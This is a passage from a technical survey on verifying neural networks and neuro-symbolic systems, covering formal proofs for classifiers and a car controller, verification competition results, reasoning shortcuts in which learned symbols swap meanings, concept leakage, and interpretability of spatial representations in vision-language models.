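Cosine similarity would also divide both sides by the length of z, but that cancels out, so the condition is linear in w. The classifier's last layer is linear too, so a solver can search for a counterexample in a few seconds at most.

Mangal and colleagues tested a ResNet18 classifier on RIVAL10, a set of about 26,000 photographs in ten classes, with human labels for 18 attributes such as wheels and wings. The classifier was right on 96.7% of test photographs. They used the labels to derive 522 comparisons that should hold, such as wheels ranking above wings for trucks. On test photographs of trucks, most of the comparisons held, except those involving the attribute "text".

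The proofs were much less successful. For each class, the solver searched a box in feature space spanning each feature's lowest to highest value among photographs the classifier had assigned to that class. Mangal and colleagues also tried smaller boxes for groups of similar photographs, 11 for trucks and 10 for cars. All the comparisons held in only three of these boxes, and each of the three contained a single point, so the proofs covered no more than a test on one image would. With CLIP itself as the classifier, the solver found a counterexample in every case.

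The solver checks only the last layer and the map, not the layers that turn pixels into features, so Mangal and colleagues overstate the result when they conclude that proofs are possible even for very large models. The boxes stand in for what those earlier layers can produce. Suppose two features always rise together in real photographs, from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The box also contains (1, 0), which no photograph produces, so a counterexample there may be meaningless. A new photograph might produce (1.2, 1.2), which lies outside the box, so a proof would not cover it.

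The map is also imperfect, explaining about 79% of the variation in CLIP's vectors on test photographs. In one case, CLIP recognized a plane from the photograph but labelled the mapped features "ship". In these proofs, "wheels" means a direction computed from captions, which may differ from what a person means by the word. None of the 18 attributes is a relation between two objects, so the study doesn't show whether this method could handle "left of".

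### The embedding gap

A verified network is usually part of a larger program. *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2025) divides a proof about the whole program into three parts. Its example is a simple car driving in a crosswind along a straight road 6 metres wide. A neural network receives the current and previous readings of the car's sideways position and returns a change in sideways velocity. The wind speed changes by at most 1 per time step, and each reading is off by at most 0.25 metres. The goal is to prove that the car never leaves the road.

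**The surrounding program.** Let c be the current reading, p the previous one and y the network's output. The first part proves that the car stays on the road if any controller, neural or not, satisfies

|y + 2c − p| < 1.25 whenever c and p are both within 3.25 metres of the centre.

The expression 2c − p gives the car's position after the next step if it kept moving at the same rate. Adding y gives its predicted position, which is less than 1.25 metres from the centre. Errors in the three readings in 2c − p (c counts twice) can add 0.75 metres, and the wind can add another metre. The car therefore stays less than 3 metres from the centre, which is half the width of the road.

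Before the network receives the readings, the program converts them from metres, between −4 and 4, to numbers from 0 to 1, using x = (reading + 4) / 8. The limit of 3.25 metres becomes 0.90625, and 2c − p becomes 16x₀ − 8x₁ − 4, where x₀ is the current reading and x₁ the previous one, both converted. The second part proves that a statement about these converted numbers implies the statement in metres.

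The third part proves the converted statement for the trained network. A verifier searches the permitted inputs for a case where 16x₀ − 8x₁ + y is at most 2.75, then for one where it is at least 5.25. If the verifier finds neither, the network satisfies the condition.

Proof assistants, in which people write proofs that a computer checks, suit the first part, and network verifiers suit the third. Neither is good at the second part, and Daggitt and colleagues call the lack of a practical method for it the *embedding gap*. Their tool, Vehicle, lets an engineer write the condition once, in metres, then generates both the verifier's queries and a statement for the proof assistant Agda.

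Suppose the car's software instead converts readings using a range of −5 to 5 metres. A reading of 3 metres becomes 0.8, which the network was trained to treat as 2.4 metres. The proofs about the road and the network would still be correct, but they would not apply to this car.

Vehicle doesn't solve the stop-sign problem, and Daggitt and colleagues say it is not easy to apply to computer vision. Its network receives two positions, and the proof assumes that the sensor is accurate to 0.25 metres. If a camera and a vision model supplied the position, someone would have to prove that accuracy for every image of the road, which again requires defining the set of all such images.

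### From a bound on a box to "left of"

A verifier can prove bounds on the boxes themselves for small changes to one photograph. The simplest method, *interval bound propagation*, starts with a range for each pixel and computes a range for every neuron, layer by layer. For example, if a neuron doubles the first pixel and subtracts the second, and the first lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and the second between 0.1 and 0.3, its output lies between 0.5 and 1.1. The last layer gives a range for each edge of the box.

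These ranges always contain the true outputs, but they can be much too wide. If two neurons both output x, which lies between 0 and 1, their difference is always 0, but interval propagation treats the two outputs as independent and gives a range of −1 to 1. According to *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026), the bounds often become useless on deep networks. Other methods track more of the dependencies between neurons but take longer.

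Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024), in *Verification for Object Detection*, used such bounds on networks that locate a handwritten digit or an airport runway. They measured the result by intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Suppose the correct box for cup B runs from 18 to 22, and the predicted box's top and bottom are exact. The verifier proves that its left edge stays between 17 and 19 and its right edge between 21 and 23. The worst case is a box from 19 to 21, with an IoU of 0.5. Bounding each step of the IoU formula separately would guarantee only 0.25. Cohen and colleagues find the exact minimum by showing that the lowest IoU always occurs at the ends of the ranges, so a program only has to check combinations of those endpoints.

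The same kind of bound can certify a relation. In the original photograph, A's right edge is at 12 and B's left edge is at 18. A is left of B for every image in the set if the highest possible value of A's right edge is no greater than the lowest possible value of B's left edge:

| Proved range around each edge | A's right edge | B's left edge | "A is left of B" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 pixels | 10 to 14 | 16 to 20 | certified |
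| 3 pixels | 9 to 15 | 15 to 21 | certified, with no room to spare |
| 4 pixels | 8 to 16 | 14 to 22 | undecided |

In the last row, the relation may still hold for every image. If brightening the photograph moves both edges 4 pixels to the right, the gap remains 6 pixels. A verifier can account for this shared movement by bounding the gap directly instead of each edge. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) similarly limits combinations of errors in key points, such as the corners of an object.

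Proving that three cups are evenly spaced requires much tighter bounds on their positions than proving that one is left of another. If each cup's centre can move by up to r pixels, the difference between the two gaps can change by up to 4r. With a tolerance of 3 pixels, r can be at most 0.75, compared with 3 for left-of. An exact relation such as "equals" cannot be certified without a tolerance.

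*LipSSD* (2026) points out that a detector produces a varying number of boxes, then discards those with low confidence and those that duplicate others. A certificate for the cups therefore has to cover their coordinates and also prove that both cups keep their boxes and labels for every input in the set. Cohen and colleagues avoided the second step because each of their networks returned a single box.

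The certificate also shows only that the detector's answer is stable, not that it is correct. If the detector swaps A and C in the original photograph, a verifier may well prove that it swaps them in every nearby image. A person therefore has to check the relation once, in the original. Because a change of 2 grey levels does not move the cups, an answer that is correct there is correct for every image the certificate covers.

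### How large a network can be verified

The size of the image change matters as much as the size of the network. Kouvaros, Leofante and colleagues (2023), in *Verification of Semantic Key Point Detection for Aircraft Pose Estimation*, tested a Boeing network with 2 million parameters that finds 16 points on a runway. They used 20 images of 112 × 112 pixels and tried to prove that none of the points moved:

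| Change to the image | Proved | Counterexample found | Timed out after three hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brightness, up to 0.05 | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| Contrast, up to 0.05 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Noise in each pixel, up to 0.00000001 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Noise in each pixel, up to 0.001 | 0 | 8 | 12 |

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, one grey level in an ordinary image is about 0.004. The successful noise proofs cover changes far too small to appear in such an image. The brightness proofs cover about 13 grey levels, a realistic change in lighting. Brightness proofs are easier because one number describes the whole change, while noise can alter each of the 12,544 pixels separately.

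The 2026 competition gives more recent figures. Its organizers report results for image classifiers whose training made them easier to verify. *Certified accuracy* is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which the verifier proves that no permitted change alters the answer. The rows below are for the narrower of two networks tested in each setting, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image:

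| Images and permitted change per pixel | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, 2 grey levels | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 grey levels | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1 grey level | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels square. A wider network was slightly more accurate at 2 grey levels, but its certified accuracy fell to 60.3% and its timeouts rose to 14.3%.

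The competition also included much larger networks. The largest vision network, VGG16, has 138 million parameters and takes images with about 150,000 input values. Some of its tasks allow only one pixel to change, so its size is a poor guide to which proofs are feasible. The vision transformers, a newer type of network, have at most 76,000 parameters and about 60% accuracy. A simplified YOLO detector takes images of 52 × 52 pixels. Its task is to prove that at least one box still identifies the same object with enough confidence. This is weaker than proving a bound on the box's position.

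*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists the same sizes for VGG16 and the vision transformers, so those tasks did not grow in a year. But support for them seems to have widened. These networks and the YOLO detector moved from the extended track in 2025 to the regular track in 2026, which requires votes from at least half the participants. The 2026 competition also introduced a format that allows several networks in one property. Xie and colleagues had to modify Marabou to do this, so specification networks should now be easier to use with other verifiers.

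A verifier can contain errors. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one, and some tasks contain hidden counterexamples to catch verifiers that wrongly report a proof. Many verifiers also model the network in exact real arithmetic, while the deployed network rounds its calculations. Vehicle currently accepts Marabou's answer without checking it, but its developers are working on proof certificates that a separate program could check.

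The VLMs discussed earlier are far larger than these networks. One with 8 billion parameters has about 100,000 times as many as the largest vision transformer classifier in the competition. For networks too large to verify, Kouvaros and colleagues suggest adding lighter checks while the system runs, which a monitor provides.

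## Do learned symbols mean what their names say?

A proof or a monitor that uses the predicate "pedestrian" depends on that predicate matching actual pedestrians. Most detectors learn this match from images in which people have labeled each object. For some systems, developers provide no such labels. They train the network together with the rules and supply only the final answers, so the network must also learn what each symbol stands for. It may learn the wrong meanings and still satisfy every rule.

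### Two symbols that trade places

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) describes systems with two parts. A *concept extractor*, usually a neural network, turns an image into concepts, which are symbols such as "pedestrian" or "red light". An *inference layer* then applies rules to the concepts and outputs an answer, such as "stop". A *reasoning shortcut* occurs when the answers are accurate and obey the rules but the concepts have the wrong meanings.

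Their main example has one rule: the car stops if there is a pedestrian or a red light, and otherwise it goes. Suppose the extractor has exchanged the two symbols:

| Scene | Correct symbols | Exchanged symbols | Action in both cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | none | none | go |
| Pedestrian only | pedestrian | red light | stop |
| Red light only | red light | pedestrian | stop |
| Both | both | both | stop |

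The action is right in every row, so training doesn't favor the correct symbols. More driving data wouldn't help, because the table already covers every combination. A network that outputs "red light" for both red lights and pedestrians, and never outputs "pedestrian", would do equally well.

Swapping the "pedestrian" and "red light" symbols matters once someone reads them or reuses them for another task. When the car stops for a pedestrian, it will give a red light as the reason. If engineers move the extractor to an ambulance that may pass red lights when no pedestrian is on the road, the ambulance will drive at pedestrians and wait at red lights on empty streets. A proof that the car stops for every "pedestrian" would show only that it stops for red lights.

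### What makes a shortcut possible

For a small task, the shortcuts are easy to count. Suppose two cups each stand on an upper or a lower shelf, and the training answers cover only whether they share a shelf. There are four arrangements, and an extractor that looks at the whole image could give each one any of four pairs of symbols, so there are 4⁴ = 256 possible assignments. To get the answers right, the extractor must give each same-shelf arrangement one of the two same-shelf pairs, and each different-shelf arrangement one of the two different-shelf pairs. So 2⁴ = 16 assignments work; one is the intended assignment and the other 15 are shortcuts. Marconato and colleagues do the same count for pairs of binary digits.

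If the extractor has to classify each cup separately, the only remaining shortcut is to swap "upper" and "lower" everywhere. This is the same ambiguity as in the mirrored scene, but vertical instead of horizontal.

According to Marconato and colleagues, the number of shortcuts depends on four things, including the rules and the set of assignments the network can learn. That set shrinks when the network has to treat each cup separately. If the rules defined each training answer as the number of cups on the upper shelf, two upper cups would give 2 and two lower cups would give 0, which would eliminate the last shortcut.

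Whether learned symbols mean what their names say also depends on the training examples. Suppose a network learns to read handwritten digits from only two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. It could read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, and both sums would still be right. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 forces the network to read 5 correctly, and therefore 4. Adding 5 + 3 = 8 then does the same for 3 and 2.

The fourth factor is the training objective. Developers can require the network to redraw each image from its symbols. This penalizes a network that reads both 2 and 5 as "4", because the symbol doesn't specify which digit to draw. It doesn't prevent the network from consistently swapping two symbols, such as reading every 2 as "5" and every 5 as "2".

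Even when the rules allow only the right meanings, accurate answers don't guarantee equally accurate symbols. Marconato and colleagues report a bound from a 2023 paper by Wang, Tsamoura and Roth for networks that classify each object separately. With two objects, the symbols' error rate can be proportional to the square root of the answers' error rate. Ignoring the constant factor, a network that gets 1% of answers wrong could get 10% of symbols wrong.

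### Shortcuts as symmetries

Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, treat shortcuts as symmetries, meaning ways of renaming the symbols that leave every rule satisfied. One simple test is to swap two names at a time and check whether every rule still holds. If any swap passes, the rules allow a shortcut. They may still allow one when every swap fails, even if they connect all the objects to one another.

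Rules can allow a wrong assignment of symbols even when exchanging any two symbols would break a rule. Suppose three photographs show a cup at three places on a turntable, and the network has to number the places 0, 1 and 2 clockwise. The rules require the second place to be one step clockwise from the first, and the third one step clockwise from the second. The correct numbering is 0, 1, 2. Exchanging any two of these numbers breaks a rule. For instance, 1, 0, 2 fails because 0 is not one step clockwise from 1. But 1, 2, 0 and 2, 0, 1 satisfy both rules, because 0 follows 2 on a turntable. Labelling any one of the photographs rules out both wrong numberings.

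Takemura and colleagues prove that deciding whether a set of rules is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete. Checking a proposed shortcut against the rules is quick, but every known method of proving that none exists takes exponential time in the worst case. Their proof translates a logical formula into rules so that each shortcut corresponds to one way of making the formula true. Counting shortcuts is therefore as hard as counting a formula's solutions. Choosing from a given list the smallest set of labels that removes all shortcuts is NP-hard.

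Ordinary cases can be much easier. Their program searched each of eight benchmark tasks in about half a second or less, stopping at 10,000 alternatives. Four of the results show the range:

| Task | Network outputs | Shortcuts | Shortcuts that use each symbol exactly once |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST-Half: sums of digits from 0 to 4 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd: a limited set of digit sums | 10 | 35 | 1 |
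| Kandinsky: patterns of coloured shapes | 8 | at least 10,000 | 3,455 |
| BDD-OIA: driving scenes | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 |

For the last two tasks, Takemura and colleagues used between two and eight made-up examples instead of the full training data, which might rule out many of these shortcuts.

They also wrote a repair program that repeatedly finds a shortcut and fixes the meaning of one output the shortcut gets wrong, by labelling it. MNIST-EvenOdd needed two labels, and BDD-OIA needed 21, one for every output. On a second driving task, also with 21 outputs, the program had not finished after 100 rounds. They attribute this to how hard it is to find a minimal repair, but the program doesn't look for a minimal one. Each round fixes a new output, so 21 rounds should have been enough, and they don't explain why the program ran longer.

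### Tying symbols to a few labelled examples

Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, reduce shortcuts by giving the network one or more labelled images of each concept. The network converts these images into feature vectors, and the average vector for a concept becomes its *prototype*. For concepts that exclude one another, such as the ten digits, a new image belongs to concept c with probability

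p(c) = exp(−d_c²) / Σ_k exp(−d_k²),

where d_c is the distance from the image's feature vector to the prototype of c, and the sum runs over all the concepts. If only "3" and "5" are possible and their squared distances are 1 and 3, the image is a "3" with probability 0.88. When an unlabelled image breaks a rule, training moves its vector mainly towards or away from prototypes that are already near it. An ordinary network has no such anchor and can change its symbols in any way that satisfies the rule.

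Andolfi and Giunchiglia added prototypes to DeepProbLog, a widely used system that combines neural networks with probabilistic rules. They compared it with the original system and with a version that first trained on the same labelled images. For the first two tasks, that version also received more than 150 altered copies of the images. The table shows F1 scores for the concepts:

| Task | Labelled images | No concept labels | Training on the labels first | Prototypes |
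| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 10 | 4% | 55% | 96% |
| Kand-Logic, coloured shapes | 9 | 25% | 91% | 94% |
| BDD-OIA, driving | 126 | 8% | 5% | 16% |

The prototypes made a large difference on the digits. On the coloured shapes, most of the gain came from having labels at all, since ordinary training on those labels reached 91%. The driving score of 16% is far too low for anyone to rely on the symbols, and the spread around each driving score was larger than the improvement. The method assumes that images of the same concept lie close together in feature space. This is reasonable for handwritten digits, but pedestrians in traffic vary much more in size, pose and background.

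It also needs a label for nearly every concept. The score fell from 94% to 65% when one concept in Kand-Logic had no labelled image, and to 42% when two had none.

Other remedies worked on MNIST-EvenOdd only in combination. DeepProbLog scored 1% when Andolfi and Giunchiglia labelled every 4 and 9 in the training data, and 1% when they rewarded the network for using all its symbols. It scored 96% when they did both, but another rule-based training method scored just 31% with the same combination. In the overview by Marconato and colleagues, none of the four remedies tested on BDD-OIA, including direct labelling of concepts, prevented all shortcuts.

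### Rules that pass without teaching anything

As with PerceMon's overlap rule, an if-then rule passes whenever its condition is false, which gives a network another way to satisfy the rule without learning the intended symbol. In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Takemura and Inoue (2026) removed all labels for the digit 6 from a training set and instead supplied the rule that if an image looks like a 9 when turned upside down, it is a 6. A network can satisfy this rule by never classifying an upside-down image as a 9, and then it learns nothing about 6s.

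Their own method stores the rules in a matrix, with a row for each rule and columns for the statements it uses. If the n statements in a rule's condition have values w₁ to wₙ between 0 and 1, the condition has the value

max(0, w₁ + … + wₙ − (n − 1)).

Two statements with values of 0.9 and 0.8 combine to give 0.7, while two with values of 0.5 each combine to give 0. Training then adjusts the network outputs that led to each broken rule.

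The new method recognized 92.3% of the 6s, and DeepStochLog, an older system based on grammars, recognized 97.7%. DeepProbLog and three other rule-based systems recognized none. One of these, Semantic Loss, never called an upside-down 6 a 9, so a monitor for that rule would have reported no violations. On USPS, a second collection of handwritten digits, the new method recognized 42.4% of the 6s and DeepStochLog 56.6%. An auditor can detect shortcuts like Semantic Loss's by counting how often a rule's condition is true.

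Takemura and Inoue also tested MNIST-Half, where the training data contain only 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. These sums fix 0 and 1 but leave three ways to read the other digits. The new method's accuracy was 41.1%, which is almost exactly the share of 0s and 1s among the test images. It had evidently learned those two digits and misread the rest. Accuracy rose as the researchers added sums:

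| Sums added to the original four | New method | NeurASP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| 0 + 2 = 2 | 68.3% | 97.4% |
| 0 + 2 = 2, 0 + 3 = 3 | 80.1% | 91.7% |
| 0 + 2 = 2, 0 + 4 = 4 | 81.8% | 99.4% |
| all three | 99.5% | 99.3% |

In the second row, 0 + 2 = 2 fixes the 2, and the earlier sums then fix the 3 and the 4, so no shortcut remains. The new method still misread almost a third of the digits, so rules that allow only one meaning don't guarantee that training will find it. DeepProbLog scored 0.2% in every row. A shortcut can't explain that, because any network that got the original sums right would have to recognize 0 and 1. Its training probably failed in some other way, which makes the comparison less useful.

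Takemura and Inoue credit their method's success partly to the direct link between each network output and one logical statement. NeurASP also has this link but recognized no 6s, so they conclude that the link alone is not enough. Both experiments used only images of digits.

### Information hidden in a score

Even correctly named symbols can fail to explain an answer. In a *concept bottleneck model*, the network predicts concepts, and a learned classifier turns them into an answer instead of fixed rules. The classifier usually receives scores between 0 and 1, while a person sees only "yes" or "no". In *concept leakage*, the classifier uses information in the scores that the concepts' names don't describe.

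The three cups give a simple example. Suppose the concepts are "A is left of B" and "B is left of C", with the soft left-of score from earlier, a margin of 0 and a temperature of 2 pixels:

| Row | A left of B | B left of C | What a person sees | Sum of scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Even, centres at 10, 20, 30 | 0.993 | 0.993 | yes, yes | 1.987 |
| Uneven, centres at 10, 15, 30 | 0.924 | 0.999 | yes, yes | 1.924 |

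No rule built from left-of relations can express even spacing, but a classifier that adds the two scores can still separate these rows because a larger gap gives a higher score. If the model answers "evenly spaced" and displays the two relations as its reasons, the relations are true but do not explain the answer.

An auditor can round every score to 0 or 1 and run the classifier again. Here the two rows become identical, so the classifier has to give them the same answer. But accuracy can also drop without leakage. Rounding lowered SATURN's accuracy by about 10 points, and its soft scores carried legitimate doubt about positions. For a more specific test, the auditor can take scenes where the concept is clearly true and check whether its score still predicts something else, such as the width of the gap.

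Rounding can't remove all leakage. Ten yes-or-no concepts have 1,024 combinations, and a network that trains on the final answers can use irrelevant concepts to encode other information. For example, it might mark every uneven row as "striped". Comparing the symbols with the images would reveal this.

The learned classifier can also contain a wrong rule. Marconato and colleagues use the term *joint reasoning shortcut* for a model that gets the training answers right with wrong concepts, a wrong rule or both. In their example, a model must decide whether the sum of two digits is odd. It trains on even-even, odd-odd and odd-even pairs, but never even-odd. If the model represents odd as 1 and even as 0, subtracting the second value from the first gives the right answer for every training pair, but gives −1 instead of 1 for even-odd. Labelling the concepts may not solve this, because a model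 can have accurate concepts and still learn the wrong rule.

### Testing what a symbol stands for

The most direct test is to label a sample of images and compare the labels with the symbols. If 60 random images contain no error, the auditor can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 5%. But a random sample may miss the scenes that would reveal an error. In the driving example, the exchanged symbols look right when a frame contains both a pedestrian and a red light, or neither. If only 2% of frames show one without the other, 60 random frames have a 30% chance of including none of them. The auditor should pick such frames on purpose, since even one or two would expose a complete exchange.

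When several assignments of symbols are possible, Takemura and colleagues recommend asking next for a label for the output on which the assignments differ most. In one of their examples, two labels were enough to choose among eight assignments of four digits.

Anyone who can retrain the system can find suspicious symbols without labels. Marconato and colleagues describe a method called *bears*, which trains 5 to 10 extractors and encourages them to find different solutions. If some output "pedestrian" and others "red light" for the same image, the rules do not determine what these symbols mean. Agreement is weaker evidence that the symbols mean what their names say, because all the extractors may have found the same shortcut.

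A model may interpret single symbols accurately but still fail when they are combined. Quigley and Maynard (2026), in *A Framework for Auditing Grounding Claims*, therefore test single symbols, familiar combinations and combinations withheld from training separately. They also measure how far a symbol's meaning shifts when the input changes slightly. In their demonstration, an agent in a simple grid world interpreted all six basic words within the set tolerance but failed on a combined command it had not seen in training. Applying the stated rule to the agent's own interpretations of the single words would have given the right result, so the failure came from how the agent combined them. In the shelf example, an auditor could leave images of a red cup on the upper shelf out of training and test the model on them afterwards, even if it already recognizes red cups and upper shelves.

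Quigley and Maynard also compare performance with a chosen mechanism switched on and off, to see whether it contributes to success. With a symbolic layer, the auditor can do this by changing one symbol and checking whether the answer changes. Suppose the image shows a pedestrian and no red light, and the car stops. If setting "pedestrian" to "no" changes nothing but setting "red light" to "no" makes the car go, the stop depended on the symbol "red light". To find out what that symbol responds to, the auditor has to change the image, for example by painting out the pedestrian. If "red light" then switches off, the symbol was responding to the pedestrian. Changing a symbol's score can also reveal leakage. If raising a left-of score from 0.924 to 0.993 changes the answer while the displayed value stays "yes", the classifier used more than the relation.

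All these tests need a stated meaning to compare with, which must specify, for example, whether "left" means the image's left or the patient's left. Quigley and Maynard also distinguish the system from the auditor's instruments. If the auditor trains a separate program to translate the network's features into symbols, that program is one of the instruments, and its success does not show that the network itself uses those symbols.

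### Why fixed geometry helps only with the relation

A left-of relation that a program computes by comparing two coordinates has no learned parameters. Training can't change its meaning, so it can't be part of a reasoning shortcut. The object labels and the coordinates can still take on unintended meanings during training.

Suppose a network learns the labels "cup" and "plate" only from a rule that no cup may overlap a plate. The rule treats the two objects alike, so the network can swap the labels and still satisfy it, even though the program computes every overlap correctly. If the rule instead requires each cup to be left of a plate, swapping the labels violates it in any photograph with one cup and one plate. Fixed geometry can therefore help determine which label belongs to which object, but only when the rule treats the two objects differently.

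This protection also depends on where the coordinates come from. If the network learns its boxes from the same rule, it can swap the labels and mirror the boxes, and "cup left of plate" will hold again. Training the detector on boxes drawn by people prevents this, because a mirrored box would not match the drawn one. To check meaning, the auditor then only needs to test, on a sample of labelled images, whether the boxes labelled "cup" contain cups.

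## What do learned features encode that the relations leave out?

Even if every symbol means what its name says, the relations between the symbols leave out most of what the model computed from the image. Suppose a photograph of a shelf is 40 pixels wide and shows three cups, A, B and C, each with a bounding box that is 4 pixels wide and starts at a whole pixel. There are 3,654 ways to place the cups so that A is before B and B is before C. If the cups stay level, all 3,654 arrangements have the same rectangle relations. Repainting the cups or changing the wallpaper produces many more images with those relations.

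The learned features usually differ from one of these images to the next, so many sets of features map to the same relations. Let F stand for the features of an image, R(F) for the relations that the symbolic layer computes, and Y(F) for the model's answer. Suppose an auditor finds two images with

R(F₁) = R(F₂) but Y(F₁) ≠ Y(F₂).

If a model gives different answers for two images with the same relations, no rule based only on those relations can account for the difference, because the rule receives the same input both times. One such pair proves that the answer depends on something else. If the answer never changes while the relations stay the same, the relations are enough to predict it, but the network may still compute it in another way.

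Such pairs are easy to produce for image classifiers. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) tested OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, on photographs with a misleading word written across them. With large lettering, the attack succeeded on 39% of the images, even though the writing did not move any objects. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes a classifier that used graffiti as evidence for the class "freight car". Switching off the graffiti feature, and similar features for other classes, barely changed overall accuracy (84.8%, compared with 84.9%). But the classifier became better at telling real members of a class from images that contained only the misleading cue, and the average AUROC rose from 0.854 to 0.904. A freight car has the same bounding box with or without graffiti, so the spatial relations would not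 have revealed that the classifier relied on it.

### Holding the relations fixed

An auditor can measure how much a VLM's spatial answers depend on things that the relations omit:

1. Choose a question that a relation settles, such as "Is cup A left or right of cup B?"
2. Record the margin M, which is the model's score for "left" minus its score for "right".
3. Change the texture, the context or the depth of the scene, and use the symbolic layer to confirm that the relations are still the same.
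4. Exchange the two cups in another copy of the image, which should reverse the answer.
5. Compare the two effects by computing

s = mean |M(variant) − M(original)| / mean |M(exchanged) − M(original)|.

Suppose the original margin is 4 and exchanging the cups changes it to −4. If repainting the cups reduces the margin to 3.5, s is about 0.06. If replacing the shelf with a kitchen counter reduces the margin to 1, s is about 0.38. The answer is "left" in both variants, so recording only the answers would not show how much the background contributed.

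Depth is the hardest of the three to change alone, because a cup shrinks in the image as it moves away. Doubling the cup's size and its distance from the camera keeps its outline the same. The answer to a question such as "Do the cups touch?" should change with depth, so a large s in that case shows that the relations are missing a relevant fact, not that the model made a mistake. The auditor should also try a trivial edit, such as faint noise, to see how much the margin moves when nothing relevant has changed.

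Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, compared the effect of mirroring an image with the effect of changing its colours. For the colours, they divided by the difference that the colour change had made to the answer, which was so small that the ratio varied between about −20 and 20. Dividing by the effect of swapping the objects avoids this problem, provided that swapping them affects the model's answer.

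### A position attached to a word

In a typical VLM, a *vision encoder* turns each image patch into a list of numbers. A language model then processes these lists together with the words of the question. Each patch and each word, or part of a word, is a *token* with an activation that changes from layer to layer. A mechanism called attention copies information between tokens.

Kang and colleagues used activation patching to find which tokens carry an object's position. They ran a model on a photograph and on its mirror image, then replaced some activations from one run with those from the other. Replacing the activations at the image patches changed the answer in early layers but not in later ones. Replacing those at the text tokens had more effect in later layers. Replacing only those at the words for the objects changed the answer in a narrow band of middle layers. For a question about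 a cup, this suggests that information about the cup's position passes from the image patches to the word "cup", and from there to the rest of the model.

To isolate the position, they placed objects in each cell of a 4 × 4 grid. Let φₒ(i, j) be the activation of the word for object o when the object is in cell (i, j). The first step subtracts the word's average activation over all 16 cells:

Δₒ(i, j) = φₒ(i, j) − (1/16) Σ φₒ(k, l).

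This removes whatever the word's activation has in common across all positions, including the meaning of the word. The second step averages the result over N objects:

Δ(i, j) = (1/N) Σₒ Δₒ(i, j).

The vector Δ(i, j) is the *spatial ID* of that cell. For example, in a grid with only a left and a right cell, the word "cup" might have the activation (5, 1) on the left and (5, 3) on the right. Its average is (5, 2), and subtracting that average leaves the spatial IDs (0, −1) and (0, 1). If "plate" has the activations (2, 4) and (2, 6), its spatial IDs are the same as those of "cup", even though its activations are different. Averaging the differences between right and left cells gives a horizontal direction, h, and doing the same for rows gives a vertical one.

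Across 86,400 synthetic images of 55 objects, the IDs formed an approximate grid, and the activation of the word "left" lay near the leftmost IDs. Kang and colleagues give a reason to expect this pattern. If attention copies the cup's patch into the word "cup", it also copies the patch's position code. Subtracting the average then removes the content and leaves a fixed linear transformation of that code. A linear fit from the position codes to the IDs in three dimensions explained about 85% or more of the variation. They call their derivation minimal and accept that the real computation may be more distributed and less linear.

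### Moving an object without changing the image

If spatial IDs encode an object's position, replacing one should have the same effect as moving the object. Kang and colleagues added the ID of a new position to the object's word and subtracted the ID of the mirrored position. Across 11 VLMs, this reversed a median of about 64% of answers, while random vectors of the same length reversed 29.5%.

The comparison with noise is essential because Kang and colleagues scaled each ID to five times the length of the word's own activation, and almost any vector of that size could disrupt the model. They also reported results for the three layers where the IDs had the largest effect, and noise results for those same layers, which favours the IDs somewhat. The remaining gap of about 35 points is still good evidence that the vector's direction matters, and not just its size.

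The IDs also affected answers about other relations. Moving a subject's ID away from a second object made "far" more likely, and moving it between two objects made the model more likely to answer that the subject was between them. In another test, two images showed the same objects in the same places with their colours swapped. Replacing the activations of the colour words changed the answer, but replacing those of the object's word had no effect in the example shown. The model apparently uses position to work out which colour belongs to which object, so a question with no spatial word can still depend on a spatial feature.

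LLaVA-1.5 does not have a separate direction for depth in these IDs. The IDs that made "above" more likely also made "in front" more likely, and the activations of the height and depth words nearly coincided along the spatial directions. The paper's text and a figure caption are inconsistent about which words coincide, since one pairs "above" with "behind" and the other pairs it with "front", but either way height and depth are not separated. A symbolic layer that read the IDs would get a usable left-right order, but could mistake a difference in height for one in depth.

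### Position outside the objects

A VLM also stores position outside the words in the question. In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) studied five VLMs with images much like the shelf, such as three coloured squares in a row. They asked each model for the colour of the square on a given side of another.

They took the activation of the question's last token from a second run, which had different colours and a different direction, and put it into the first run. In Qwen2-VL-7B, doing this in layers 0 to 19 had no effect. Suppose the correct answer was the colour of the first square in the original run and of the third square in the second run. In layers 20 to 22, the swap changed the answer to the colour of the third square in the original image. From layer 23 onwards, it changed the answer to the colour of the third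 square in the second image. The model had evidently selected a place in the row before it retrieved the colour.

To find the source of this order, Cui and colleagues trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that computes weighted sums of activations, on the output of the vision encoder. The probe learned to predict which of the three places a patch inside an object belonged to, and was nearly perfect on new images. When they applied it to the background, it gave whole strips of the image the same label. For example, it also labelled the wall above the middle square "middle".

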